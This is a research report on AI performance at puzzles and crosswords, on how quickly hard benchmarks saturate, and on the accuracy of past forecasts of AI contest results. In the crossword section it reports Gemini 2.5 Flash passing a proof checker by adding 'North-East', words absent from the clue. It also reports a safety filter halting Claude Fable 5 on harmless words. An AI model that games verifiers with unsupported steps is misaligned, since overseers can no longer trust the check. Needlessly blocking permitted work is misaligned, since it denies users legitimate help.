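One variant, "Ascension", starts with no digits at all. In some circled cells, the digit must equal the sum of the digits along an arrow, and identical digits can't be a chess knight's move apart. Together, these rules force the digits in a chain of five circles to increase. One of those digits must be large enough to be the sum of three digits but small enough to leave room for three larger ones. Only six fits, so the next three circles must contain seven, eight and nine. An expert found this deduction in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon turned to guessing and never found the deduction. It had a complete text description of the grid, so it could not have failed by misreading a picture.

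In May 2025, the best model solved 14% of the set of sudoku variants, and no model solved more than 2.9% of the full-size grids. By March 2026, GPT-5 had solved 25.7% of the full-size grids, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. No newer model appears to have a published score, so sudoku variants may no longer be as hard for AI as these results suggest. No human score exists for the whole set either, though the hosts of Cracking the Cryptic typically need around an hour for a variant. Computers solve ordinary sudoku in a fraction of a second, and a model that could run programs might solve many variants as quickly if it translated the unusual rules correctly. An AI team in a puzzle hunt would probably be able to run programs.

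Connections, a daily word game from the New York Times, poses the opposite difficulty, because the player finds too many ideas. The player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. Suppose the words include Venus, Earth, Saturn, Neptune, Mars, Twix, Snickers and Bounty. Five of these are planets, but Mars is also a chocolate bar. To know which four planets to group, the player has to notice that the other three chocolate bars need a fourth.

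*Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025) compared real Connections puzzles with puzzles made from groups picked at random from different days. Models did worse on the real ones, possibly because the editors choose groups that overlap. They also did worse on Connections than on grouping games made by the public. The English versions of those games were about as hard as the easiest Connections groups. There appear to be no published scores for current frontier models or for expert players.

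Fresh word puzzles are also scarce. For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), researchers wanted to use new puzzles from the weekly Sunday Puzzle on the American radio network NPR, but found too few. They wrote 39 in the same style and kept 19 after discarding those that were ambiguous or too easy.

Models that can find a right answer quickly may still struggle to give up a wrong one. In *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025), people and models played Concept, a board game in which players guess a word from a set of picture symbols. People found 92% of the words and the models 27–35%. When a model did find the word, it needed fewer guesses than people did. But when its first guesses were wrong, it often kept the same wrong interpretation, while people were better at changing theirs. The models were small or old even then, so their scores are out of date, but stronger models have shown similar problems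 since. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory of one game, while GPT-5.5 named the right idea in another but kept considering alternatives and never acted on it.

### A cryptic clue and a plausible wrong answer

A clue in a British cryptic crossword contains both a definition of the answer and a recipe for its letters, but nothing marks where one ends and the other begins. This example comes from Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*:

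> Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)

The definition is "river", and the number gives the length of the answer. "Soldiers" can be OR, for "other ranks", and "occupy a position" can mean BE. Together they make ORBE, and "around" indicates a reversal, giving EBRO, a river in Spain.

A solver who first thinks of the Erne, a river in Ireland, can also partly justify that answer. "Soldiers" could be RE (Royal Engineers), reversed to give ER, and "a position" could be NE (north-east), which together make ERNE. But this reading leaves "occupy" unused, and "around" is in the wrong place to reverse only RE.

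Chatterjee found this false solution while testing a method in which a language model writes a short program to prove that an answer fits its clue. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to prove the correct answer, EBRO, and came close to proving ERNE. The checking software first rejected NE as an abbreviation of "position", but its error message gave north-east as a meaning of NE. The model then put "North-East" into its proof, although those words are not in the clue, and the software accepted that step. The proof eventually failed on a technicality in the code.

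The model in this test had to defend whichever answer it was given, but a model that chooses its own answer can make a similar mistake by picking a word that fits the definition and neglecting the letters. Opus 5.5 did this on a Puzzling-Bench riddle whose answer was INFINITE. The riddle describes overlapping parts of the word, such as FINI for "what's done" and NITE, which sounds like night, for "quite unlit". Opus 5.5 answered "Unlimited", which has a similar meaning but the wrong letters.

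Asking models to explain the wordplay can discourage such guesses. When Chatterjee dropped this requirement, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first-pass answers fell from 98.5% to 90.1%, but the share of clues on which it ran out of time also fell, from 25% to 15%.

In a grid, letters from other answers help too. Any letter of EBRO except the first would rule out ERNE. In Chatterjee's tests on 463 clues, models solved 31–56% when given one letter and 81–94% when given three. The comparison is inexact because the two groups contained different clues and the prompts often included a list of words that fitted the known letters. Still, crossing letters help a solver catch mistakes early, a check that hard hunt puzzles often lack.

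### Crosswords at championship speed

On 10 October 2026, Chatterjee entered his system, Darmok, in the Times Crossword Championship in London, with the organisers' permission but outside the official standings. Darmok combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and compares their answers. It solved all 210 clues in the seven puzzles correctly and was faster than every human in every round. In the final, a solver with any mistake ranks below everyone with a perfect grid, regardless of speed.

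| Solver in the final | Correct clues out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Darmok | 30 | 6 min 52 s |
| Chloe Hutton | 29 | 8 min 9 s |
| Liam Hughes, the human champion | 30 | 10 min 5 s |
| Peter Steggle | 29 | 11 min 14 s |
| Mark Goodliffe, 14-time champion | 29 | 11 min 16 s |
| Matthew Marcus | 30 | 12 min 12 s |

The result is Chatterjee's own account, but the puzzles were new and the opponents were among the world's best cryptic solvers. Darmok had also solved 41 of 43 daily Times puzzles perfectly in the weeks before the championship, usually on the morning they appeared. On a test set of 16 puzzles, the 2025 version of Chatterjee's system solved 82% of the clues and completed one grid perfectly, while the 2026 version solved 99.6% and completed 14 grids perfectly.

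By then, a single model could do almost as much without the rest of the system. After the championship, Chatterjee gave GPT-6 Astra each of the seven puzzles three times in one prompt, and it solved all 21 grids perfectly. Its three attempts at the final took between 5 minutes 2 seconds and 5 minutes 38 seconds. Because the sample is only seven puzzles, Chatterjee calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 35%. But standard cryptic crosswords no longer seem to give the best models serious trouble.

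The remaining mistakes were mostly small. Chatterjee also tried Darmok on ten Mephisto puzzles, a harder weekly series full of rare words from the Chambers Dictionary. Darmok solved 97% of the clues but only five of the ten grids perfectly. Three of its four wrong answers were off by one letter, in a square that no other word crossed. In one, the wordplay spelled out HALLOA, an old form of "hello", but Darmok answered with the more familiar HOLLOA. On the championship puzzles, Google's Gemini 4 Argon twice wrote CONTEST for CONTEXT. Solvers can make this kind of error even when they understand the clue, as three of the five human finalists did.

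In some runs, models also returned no answers, even on puzzles they could solve. In 6 of 21 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon kept rechecking one or two difficult clues until it reached its output limit, and so returned none of the grid. With twice the limit, it finished all nine further attempts at the three hardest puzzles. Anthropic's safety filter stopped Claude Fable 5 in two of its 21 attempts, apparently because clues often contain harmless uses of words such as "shot" or "drug". Claude Fable 5 solved the other 19 perfectly, but its median time of almost 15 minutes per puzzle would have been too slow to win the final.

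## How long do hard reasoning tests last before models master them?

Chatterjee's system came close to mastering cryptic crosswords within a year, but most hard tests have lasted longer. On eleven hard tests, models took a median of about two years to get from the first published score to 90%, although the sample is so small that the true median could be about four years. If the trend in EnigmaEval's scores continues, models would reach 90% on it in August 2028, but the date could slip past 2030 if they still solve almost none of its hard puzzles.

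The durations, survival estimates and projected dates below are this report's own calculations from published scores.

### Eleven tests and one rule

Forecasters need to define how long a test lasts before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick a threshold that gives a convenient answer. This section measures from the first published score for a leading AI system to the first published score of 90% or more. If no system has scored 90% on a test, the test is treated as censored, and its duration is counted only up to its latest published score.

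| Test | What it contains | First score | Last score counted | Months (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | About 20%, 2020 | 98%, about March 2026 | 70 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 43.9%, September 2020 | 91.8%, December 2024 | 51 |
| MATH | School competition mathematics | 6.9%, March 2021 | Almost perfect, December 2024 | 45 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 39%, November 2023 | 91.9%, November 2025 | 24 |
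| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in software projects | 49.0%, October 2024 | 95.0%, July 2026 | 21 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 3.0%, May 2025 | 92.5%, July 2026 | 14 |
| EnigmaEval | Puzzle-hunt puzzles | 5.65%, February 2025 | 39.28%, October 2026 | 20, censored |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Expert questions in many subjects | 13.4%, early 2025 | 61.4%, September 2026 | 19, censored |
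| Sudoku-Bench, full-size grids | Sudoku variants | 2.9%, May 2025 | 25.7%, March 2026 | 10, censored |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Games without instructions | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6, censored |

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives the scores for MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. It lists the first MMLU score under GPT-3's release date, May 2020, but the test came out that September. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 reached almost perfect accuracy on MATH in December 2024. The tests' creators and Google published MATH's first score and both GPQA scores. The 91.9% GPQA score is for a subset called GPQA Diamond. Understanding AI gives the first score for Humanity's Last Exam.

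*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. The corrected set has 43 problems, two of which are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* scores models on the 41 private ones, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers.

The ARC-AGI-1 row fits the rule less well because its first score came from a specialised program rather than a language model. Some tests may also have earlier 90% scores than the ones listed, which would make their durations shorter. PuzzleWorld is missing because it overlaps with EnigmaEval.

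### The median duration

The seven tests that reached 90% took 34 months on average, but that figure leaves out the four censored cases. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, includes them. At each time when at least one test reaches 90%, let *n* be the number of tests still in the count just before and *d* the number that reach 90%. The share of tests still below 90% after time *t* is then

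S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each such time up to *t*. In *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026), the same formula estimates how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of the study.

| Months since first score | Tests still in the count | Tests reaching 90% | Share still below 90% (own calculation) |
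|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 2 | 78% |
| 21 | 5 | 1 | 62% |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 47% |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 31% |
| 51 | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

ARC-AGI-3 and Sudoku-Bench are counted only through months 6 and 10, so nine tests remain at month 14. Models reach 90% on two of them that month, so the share of tests still below 90% falls to 7/9, or 78%. Humanity's Last Exam and EnigmaEval are counted only through months 19 and 20, which leaves five tests at month 21. Models reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified that month, and the share drops to 78% × 4/5, or 62%. It falls below half at month 24, so the median time for models to reach 90% is 24 months.

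The median of 24 months is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 21 to 51 months. Removing any one of the four tests on which models reached 90% fastest would raise the median to 45 months. Counting ARC-AGI-3 as mastered, because Astra scored 99.9% on it with the Provider Adapter harness, would leave it at 24.

In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks last for months and very good ones for a year or two. Kaliaperumal thinks turnover has sped up, from about four years for MMLU to two for SWE-bench Verified. Recent tests probably do reach 90% faster than older ones, though the difference is smaller than the tests that have already reached it suggest. In the table, the three tests that began before 2022 took 45 months or more, and every later one that reached 90% took 24 or less. But a test that began in 2024 can only have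 reached 90% by now if it did so quickly, so a fairer comparison includes the unfinished tests. For the eight tests that began in November 2023 or later, the Kaplan–Meier median is 21 months, and two-thirds were still below 90% at 20 months. None of the three older tests had reached 90% at 20 months either.

To forecast the MIT Mystery Hunt, it helps to estimate how much longer EnigmaEval will last, given that it has already lasted 20 months. Five tests in the table lasted longer than that, and models had reached 90% on four of them by month 59, which for EnigmaEval is January 2030. That gives a base rate of 80% for models reaching 90% on EnigmaEval by then, but with only five cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%.

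### Are these eleven tests typical?

Benchmarks become famous partly because models make striking progress on them. A test on which scores barely move gets few headlines, and people may stop testing models on it, so a list of well-known tests probably overrepresents those that models mastered quickly.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader set of 60 text benchmarks to find those that no longer separate the best models, regardless of how high the scores are. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the estimated error in that gap. An index near 1 means the leaders are too close to tell apart. The paper counts a test as saturated if its index is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 were. Among tests up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years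 old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If nearly half of the tests over five years old can still separate the best models, 24 months looks too short for benchmarks in general. However, the two measures can give different results. If the top five models score between 90% and 99% on a test, it has passed the 90% threshold but may still separate them. If they all score 40%, the test counts as saturated on the index although no model has mastered it, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation when they can identify it. EnigmaEval is far from saturated on either measure. Its top five scores range from 39.28% to 23.51%, which gives an index of about 0.13 by this report's calculation.

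Another check is to look at every test on a site, not just the famous ones. In October 2026, the front page of Scale Labs showed 18 leaderboards where higher scores are better. By this report's count, the best score was at least 90% on only two, and both were versions of the same software test. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures paid remote work, the best score was 21.25%.

That sample has the opposite bias, because sites tend to retire tests as they become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. It also lists the original Humanity's Last Exam, which has a newer Diamond version, although models are far from 90% on the original. If nobody runs the original on future models, there will be no record of when models mastered it.

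Designers also choose how hard a test is for current models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) is a set of knowledge tests with questions selected to be of medium difficulty for the models available on 24 August 2026. On one of the tests, models were meant to score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of 108 models scored in that range and 22 scored above it. Scores ranged from zero to 91.6%, so the test still separated models, but by then it was no longer hard for the best ones.

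Puzzle writers designed EnigmaEval's puzzles for people, from beginners to experts, years before anyone thought of giving them to a language model. Models should take longer to go from 10% to 90% on a test with such a wide range of difficulty than on one whose problems are all about equally hard, because they have to pass several levels on the way. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, while EnigmaEval's best score rose by only 34 points in 20 months.

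Keeping the questions secret seems to have made little difference in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests held up better because more questions can reveal smaller differences between models. EnigmaEval has 1,161 puzzles, which should help it keep ranking models but won't stop them from reaching 90%.

### When the test itself is wrong

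The rise in FrontierMath scores to 97.6% spans two versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. A model that solved all 50 could have scored as low as 62% on the original version if all 19 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a then-record 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old set, which is not directly comparable with Astra's score on the new one. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across models but left the rankings broadly similar.

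OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set, with their solutions. This access does not appear to have helped its models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 problems and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the others.

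Humanity's Last Exam also changed, but much sooner after its release. By April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the exam's creators had removed questions in which the public had found errors, along with questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. They replaced some from a reserve pool and fixed the total at 2,500. Models scored about the same on the new version, so the change has little effect on the count.

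Errors in a test matter most once models score above 90%, because they make up a larger share of the remaining questions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that could reject a correct solution. Those tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% five months later. A programmer working only from the bug descriptions would probably fail many of them, so the high score may partly reflect familiarity with the projects. Akhtar and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly depend on what models saw in training.

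Training on similar material can have the same effect without any leak. Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. But on Witness, a separate benchmark of unseen puzzles, Kaliaperumal found that the model was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Models could likewise reach 90% on EnigmaEval well before they can solve a new puzzle hunt.

### Extending the EnigmaEval curve

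A base rate ignores how far a test has already come. A logistic curve uses the scores themselves and assumes that

logit p(t) = a + bt

where *p* is the best score, *t* is time and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The odds then grow by the same factor every year. The score rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses the same shape to forecast benchmark scores. Kaliaperumal fitted the curve to 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified and found that the odds of solving a task grew about 5.8-fold a year.

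The EnigmaEval series has only three points. With *t* in years since February 2025, they are:

| Date | t | Best score | Logit (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | 5.65% | −2.82 |
| July 2025 | 0.42 | 13.09% | −1.89 |
| October 2026 | 1.67 | 39.28% | −0.44 |

A least-squares line through these points has a = −2.66 and b = 1.37, so the odds grow about 3.9-fold a year. A score of 90% has odds of 9 and a logit of 2.20. Solving 2.20 = −2.66 + 1.37t gives t = 3.55 years, which is August 2028.

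Small choices move this date by months. Kaliaperumal dates the release of Claude Fable 5 to July 2026, and if the last point belongs there, the curve reaches 90% in February 2028. Growth was also faster in the first five months than afterwards, and if it continues at the later rate, the curve reaches 90% in January 2029.

Three other tests give some idea of how well the method works, again by this report's calculation. A line through four SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to November 2025 would have predicted 90% in July 2026, which is when it happened. For FrontierMath Tier 4, a line through the 5% of July 2025 and the 31.3% that *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* gives for December 2025 would also have predicted 90% in July 2026, two months too early. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90%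 or more by the end of the year at only 4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a line through the early score of 13.4% and the 44.7% that Gemini 3.1 had reached by about March 2026 would have predicted 63% for September, when the actual score was 61.4%.

These results are encouraging, but the first two tests are in the table because models reached 90% on them, and none of the predictions extended more than ten months ahead, compared with almost two years for the EnigmaEval projection.

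### What if the ceiling is lower, or the hard puzzles lag?

The basic curve assumes that a perfect solver would score 100%. EnigmaEval probably has fewer errors in its answer key than most benchmarks because real teams solved many of its puzzles at live events. But its automatic grader compares text strings, so it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a transcription error could make a puzzle impossible. To allow for such items, the curve can level off at a ceiling *L* below 100%, with logit(p/L) in place of logit p.

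The hard split is a bigger problem, since a model must solve about half of it to reach 90% overall. The last three rows of the next table use an assumed score for that split because no current one is available. The normal split's score is then calculated from the 39.28% overall score, and the odds on both splits are projected to grow at the rate the normal split's odds have grown since February 2025.

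| Assumption | EnigmaEval reaches 90% (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| One curve, ceiling of 100% | August 2028 |
| One curve, ceiling of 95% | January 2029 |
| One curve, ceiling of 92% | August 2029 |
| One curve, ceiling of 90% or lower | Never above 90% |
| Separate curves, hard split now at 17% | October 2028 |
| Separate curves, hard split now at 1% | November 2029 |
| Separate curves, hard split now at 0.1% | April 2031 |

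Epoch AI's phrase "near zero" could mean either 1% or 0.1%, and the choice changes the forecast by 17 months. A single run couldn't distinguish the two, since 1% of 235 puzzles is about two and 0.1% is less than one. If the phrase means 1%, models would pass 90% on the normal split by about March 2028, then need another year and a half for the rest of the test.

For a forecast about the MIT Mystery Hunt, the score on the hard puzzles matters more than the total score. On the same assumptions, models would solve about 95% of the hard puzzles in January 2030 if they can solve 17% now, 58% if they can solve 1%, and 12% if they can solve 0.1%.

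The separate curves also assume that scores on hard puzzles will grow at the same steady rate as scores on easy ones. Scores that start near zero often don't follow this pattern. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on 20 types of logic puzzle, and models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from around November. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose with even less warning. ARC Prize recorded 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both lower than the best score at launch, and a curve fitted at that point would have been flat. A few months later, Astra scored 62.7%.

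A score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from solving its first puzzle. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that a test can compare models only while they score in its middle range, since a bad model and a terrible one both get 0%. The 2025 paper of the same name adds that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Scores on the hard split could therefore rise sharply well before 2029. They could also stay near zero for longer than any of the rows allow, because nothing in the published data shows that they have begun to rise.

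### Do general measures of progress agree?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty, then predicts the model's score from the difference. The predicted score is a logistic (S-shaped) function of that difference, so if capability rises steadily, scores on each test follow a logistic curve over time. The index can therefore show whether it is reasonable to assume that the odds of a correct answer on EnigmaEval will keep growing at the same rate.

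The trend shows no slowdown so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI put it at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, at 150.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the following April, at 161.3. That is a gain of nearly 11 points in six and a half months, although the gap between two models is a noisy measure of a trend. Leading models have also been overtaken quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the model ranked first of 147 when it came out in November 2025 and has since dropped to 55th of 240.

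The index can't show whether the pace will last until 2028. If progress on EnigmaEval ran at half its past rate from October 2026, the basic curve would reach 90% in July 2030, after that year's hunt. At double the past rate, it would reach 90% in September 2027.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates by other groups are closer to four months.

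This measure has a ceiling even though it isn't a percentage, because METR needs tasks long enough that the best models fail them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

Agreement between the two measures also adds little confidence, because they are less independent than they look. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability estimates predict METR's time horizons well.

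Neither measure translates directly into puzzles. A model that can complete half of the software tasks that take a person a full working day may still fail a puzzle that four people solve in much less time. Suppose a team of four beginners finishes the seven puzzles of a Puzzled Pint evening in two hours. That is a little over an hour of human work per puzzle, far below a 16-hour horizon. Yet the best model on EnigmaEval's leaderboard still fails at least half of the normal puzzles.

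## How accurate were earlier forecasts of AI contest results?

Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated how well AI systems would do in mathematics. Forecasts from 2025 were much closer, and some were too high. The bias is in people's judgement, so this record justifies moving a forecast based on judgement somewhat earlier (by about half a year if its median date is January 2030), but not a date that comes from extending a curve, such as August 2028 for EnigmaEval.

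The table lists forecasts with a known or nearly known outcome. "Too late" means that AI systems got there before the forecast date.

| Made in | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | When will AI match the top Putnam competitors? | 2051 | Probably December 2025 | About 25 years too late |
| Mid-2021 | Forecasters on Hypermind | Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
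| Early 2022 | Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Will AI reach IMO gold in 2022–2025? | Under 8% and over 16% | Yes, in July 2025 | Both thought it unlikely |
| Summer 2022 | AI researchers, repeat survey | When will AI match the top Putnam competitors? | 2027 | Probably December 2025 | 1–2 years too late |
| October 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Will AI reach IMO gold by 2025? | 2.3% and 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 | Both thought it unlikely |
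| By February 2025 | 42 Metaculus users | When will AI win IOI gold? | 28 November 2025 | 3 February 2025 | 10 months too late |
| February 2025 | 284 Metaculus users | When will an open-source AI win IMO gold? | 7 April 2026 | July 2026, if NVIDIA's system counts | 3 months too early |
| 2025 | Expert panel | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 | 14% | 33% on one problem set | 19 points too low |
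| November 2025 | 19 Metaculus users | When will AI score 85% on ARC? | 18 June 2026 | About March 2026, if ARC-AGI-1 counts | 3 months too late |

### Mathematics forecasts from 2016 to 2022

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones. The median answer for matching the top competitors in the Putnam math contest was 2051, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new respondents, and the median fell to 2027.

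No published ranking compares Nomos's result on the December 2025 problems with those of the human competitors, so it is uncertain whether the result counts as parity. If it does, the first survey was wrong by 25 years and the second by a year or two, which means the researchers had corrected most of their error before the event.

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, of the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in each of the next four years. The best MATH score was then 6.9%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, according to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, but a Google model reached 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 52% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt.

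The forecasters also gave ranges, which were too narrow. Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in*, places the result in the far right tail of their distributions. The ranges were narrow partly because the forecasting website, Hypermind, limited how wide a range people could enter, as one participant explains in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*. The same participant thought the result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit.

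*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a year later, Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, were well calibrated for June 2023, while the Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved. Seeing one large surprise seems to have helped some forecasters more than others.

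### The bet on IMO gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, disagreed about how suddenly AI capabilities would arrive and looked for a question on which their predictions would differ. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions.

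They agreed to settle the bet in "epistemic credit" instead of money. Each forecaster's credit depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to whatever happened:

- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won a gold medal, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did. One commenter objected that this update was far too large because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that a smaller update would be reasonable.

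Yudkowsky and Christiano also described the event differently. Yudkowsky referred to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", according to another copy of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He worried that a rule requiring the model to be open source could stop the question from resolving yes even if a capable system existed. Christiano later clarified, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that his 8% was for a system built before the contest. Google's official result in July 2025 fits both descriptions, so the difference didn't matter.

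Luck affected the outcome. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because an AI system would have four attempts and might get an easy paper. Epoch AI points out that the five problems the systems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Those five were just enough for gold, so if one had been a little harder, AI could not have won gold before 2026 and Christiano's 8% would have looked sensible. The market probability was still only 45% on 12 July 2025, and it rose to 93% after OpenAI announced its score.

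The same result settled a question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments). Superforecasters gave IMO gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On the scale that Christiano and Yudkowsky used, the experts would score almost two bits higher than the superforecasters.

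Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Across the three tests and the IMO, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. However, the expert figures may come from very few people. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, only five experts in the field gave forecasts on one of the tournament's other AI questions, and only nine on another.

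### Smaller errors in 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts of end-of-2025 scores on five benchmarks with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research and where 1 is the level of human experts, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

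The forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, by 20 points. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Some had reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. SWE-bench Verified did too, but it didn't pass 90% until the following July.

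Some Metaculus forecasts were too early and others too late. When the question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022) resolved in February 2025, the median forecast was 28 November 2025, about ten months too late. The question resolved about six months before OpenAI's strong result at the 2025 IOI, so the resolution can't have depended on that contest. Measured against the IOI result, the error would have been about four months.

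Metaculus users answering *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) expected IMO gold slightly too soon. NVIDIA's system earned an official gold-level score in July 2026, three months later than the median forecast they had made in February 2025. It is unclear whether the system meets the question's definition of open source, or whether another open model reached gold earlier. NVIDIA's official gold came a year after Google's, which gives some idea of how much an extra condition, such as being open source, can delay an outcome. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) concerns a prize with its own conditions, and users gave about a 36% chance that nobody would win it before 2028.

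Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) is harder to judge because there are several versions of ARC. If the question refers to ARC-AGI-1, its November 2025 median of 18 June 2026 was at most three months too late. If it refers to ARC-AGI-2, on which models passed 85% in July 2026, the median was about a month too early. The question may also limit how much computing an entrant can use, in which case neither date settles how accurate the forecast was.

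The forecasting questions about the Miklós Schweitzer competition have no known outcome yet. In this Hungarian contest, university students have several days to solve very hard problems and may use books. In January 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI solve half the questions* (2023) was 6 November 2026, and it later moved to 15 December 2026. The median in Metaculus' *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score* (2022) moved earlier, from 11 March 2030 in July 2025 to 17 July 2029 in August, after the first IMO gold scores. Only 18 people had forecast the first question and about 35 the second, so a few new forecasts could explain either change.

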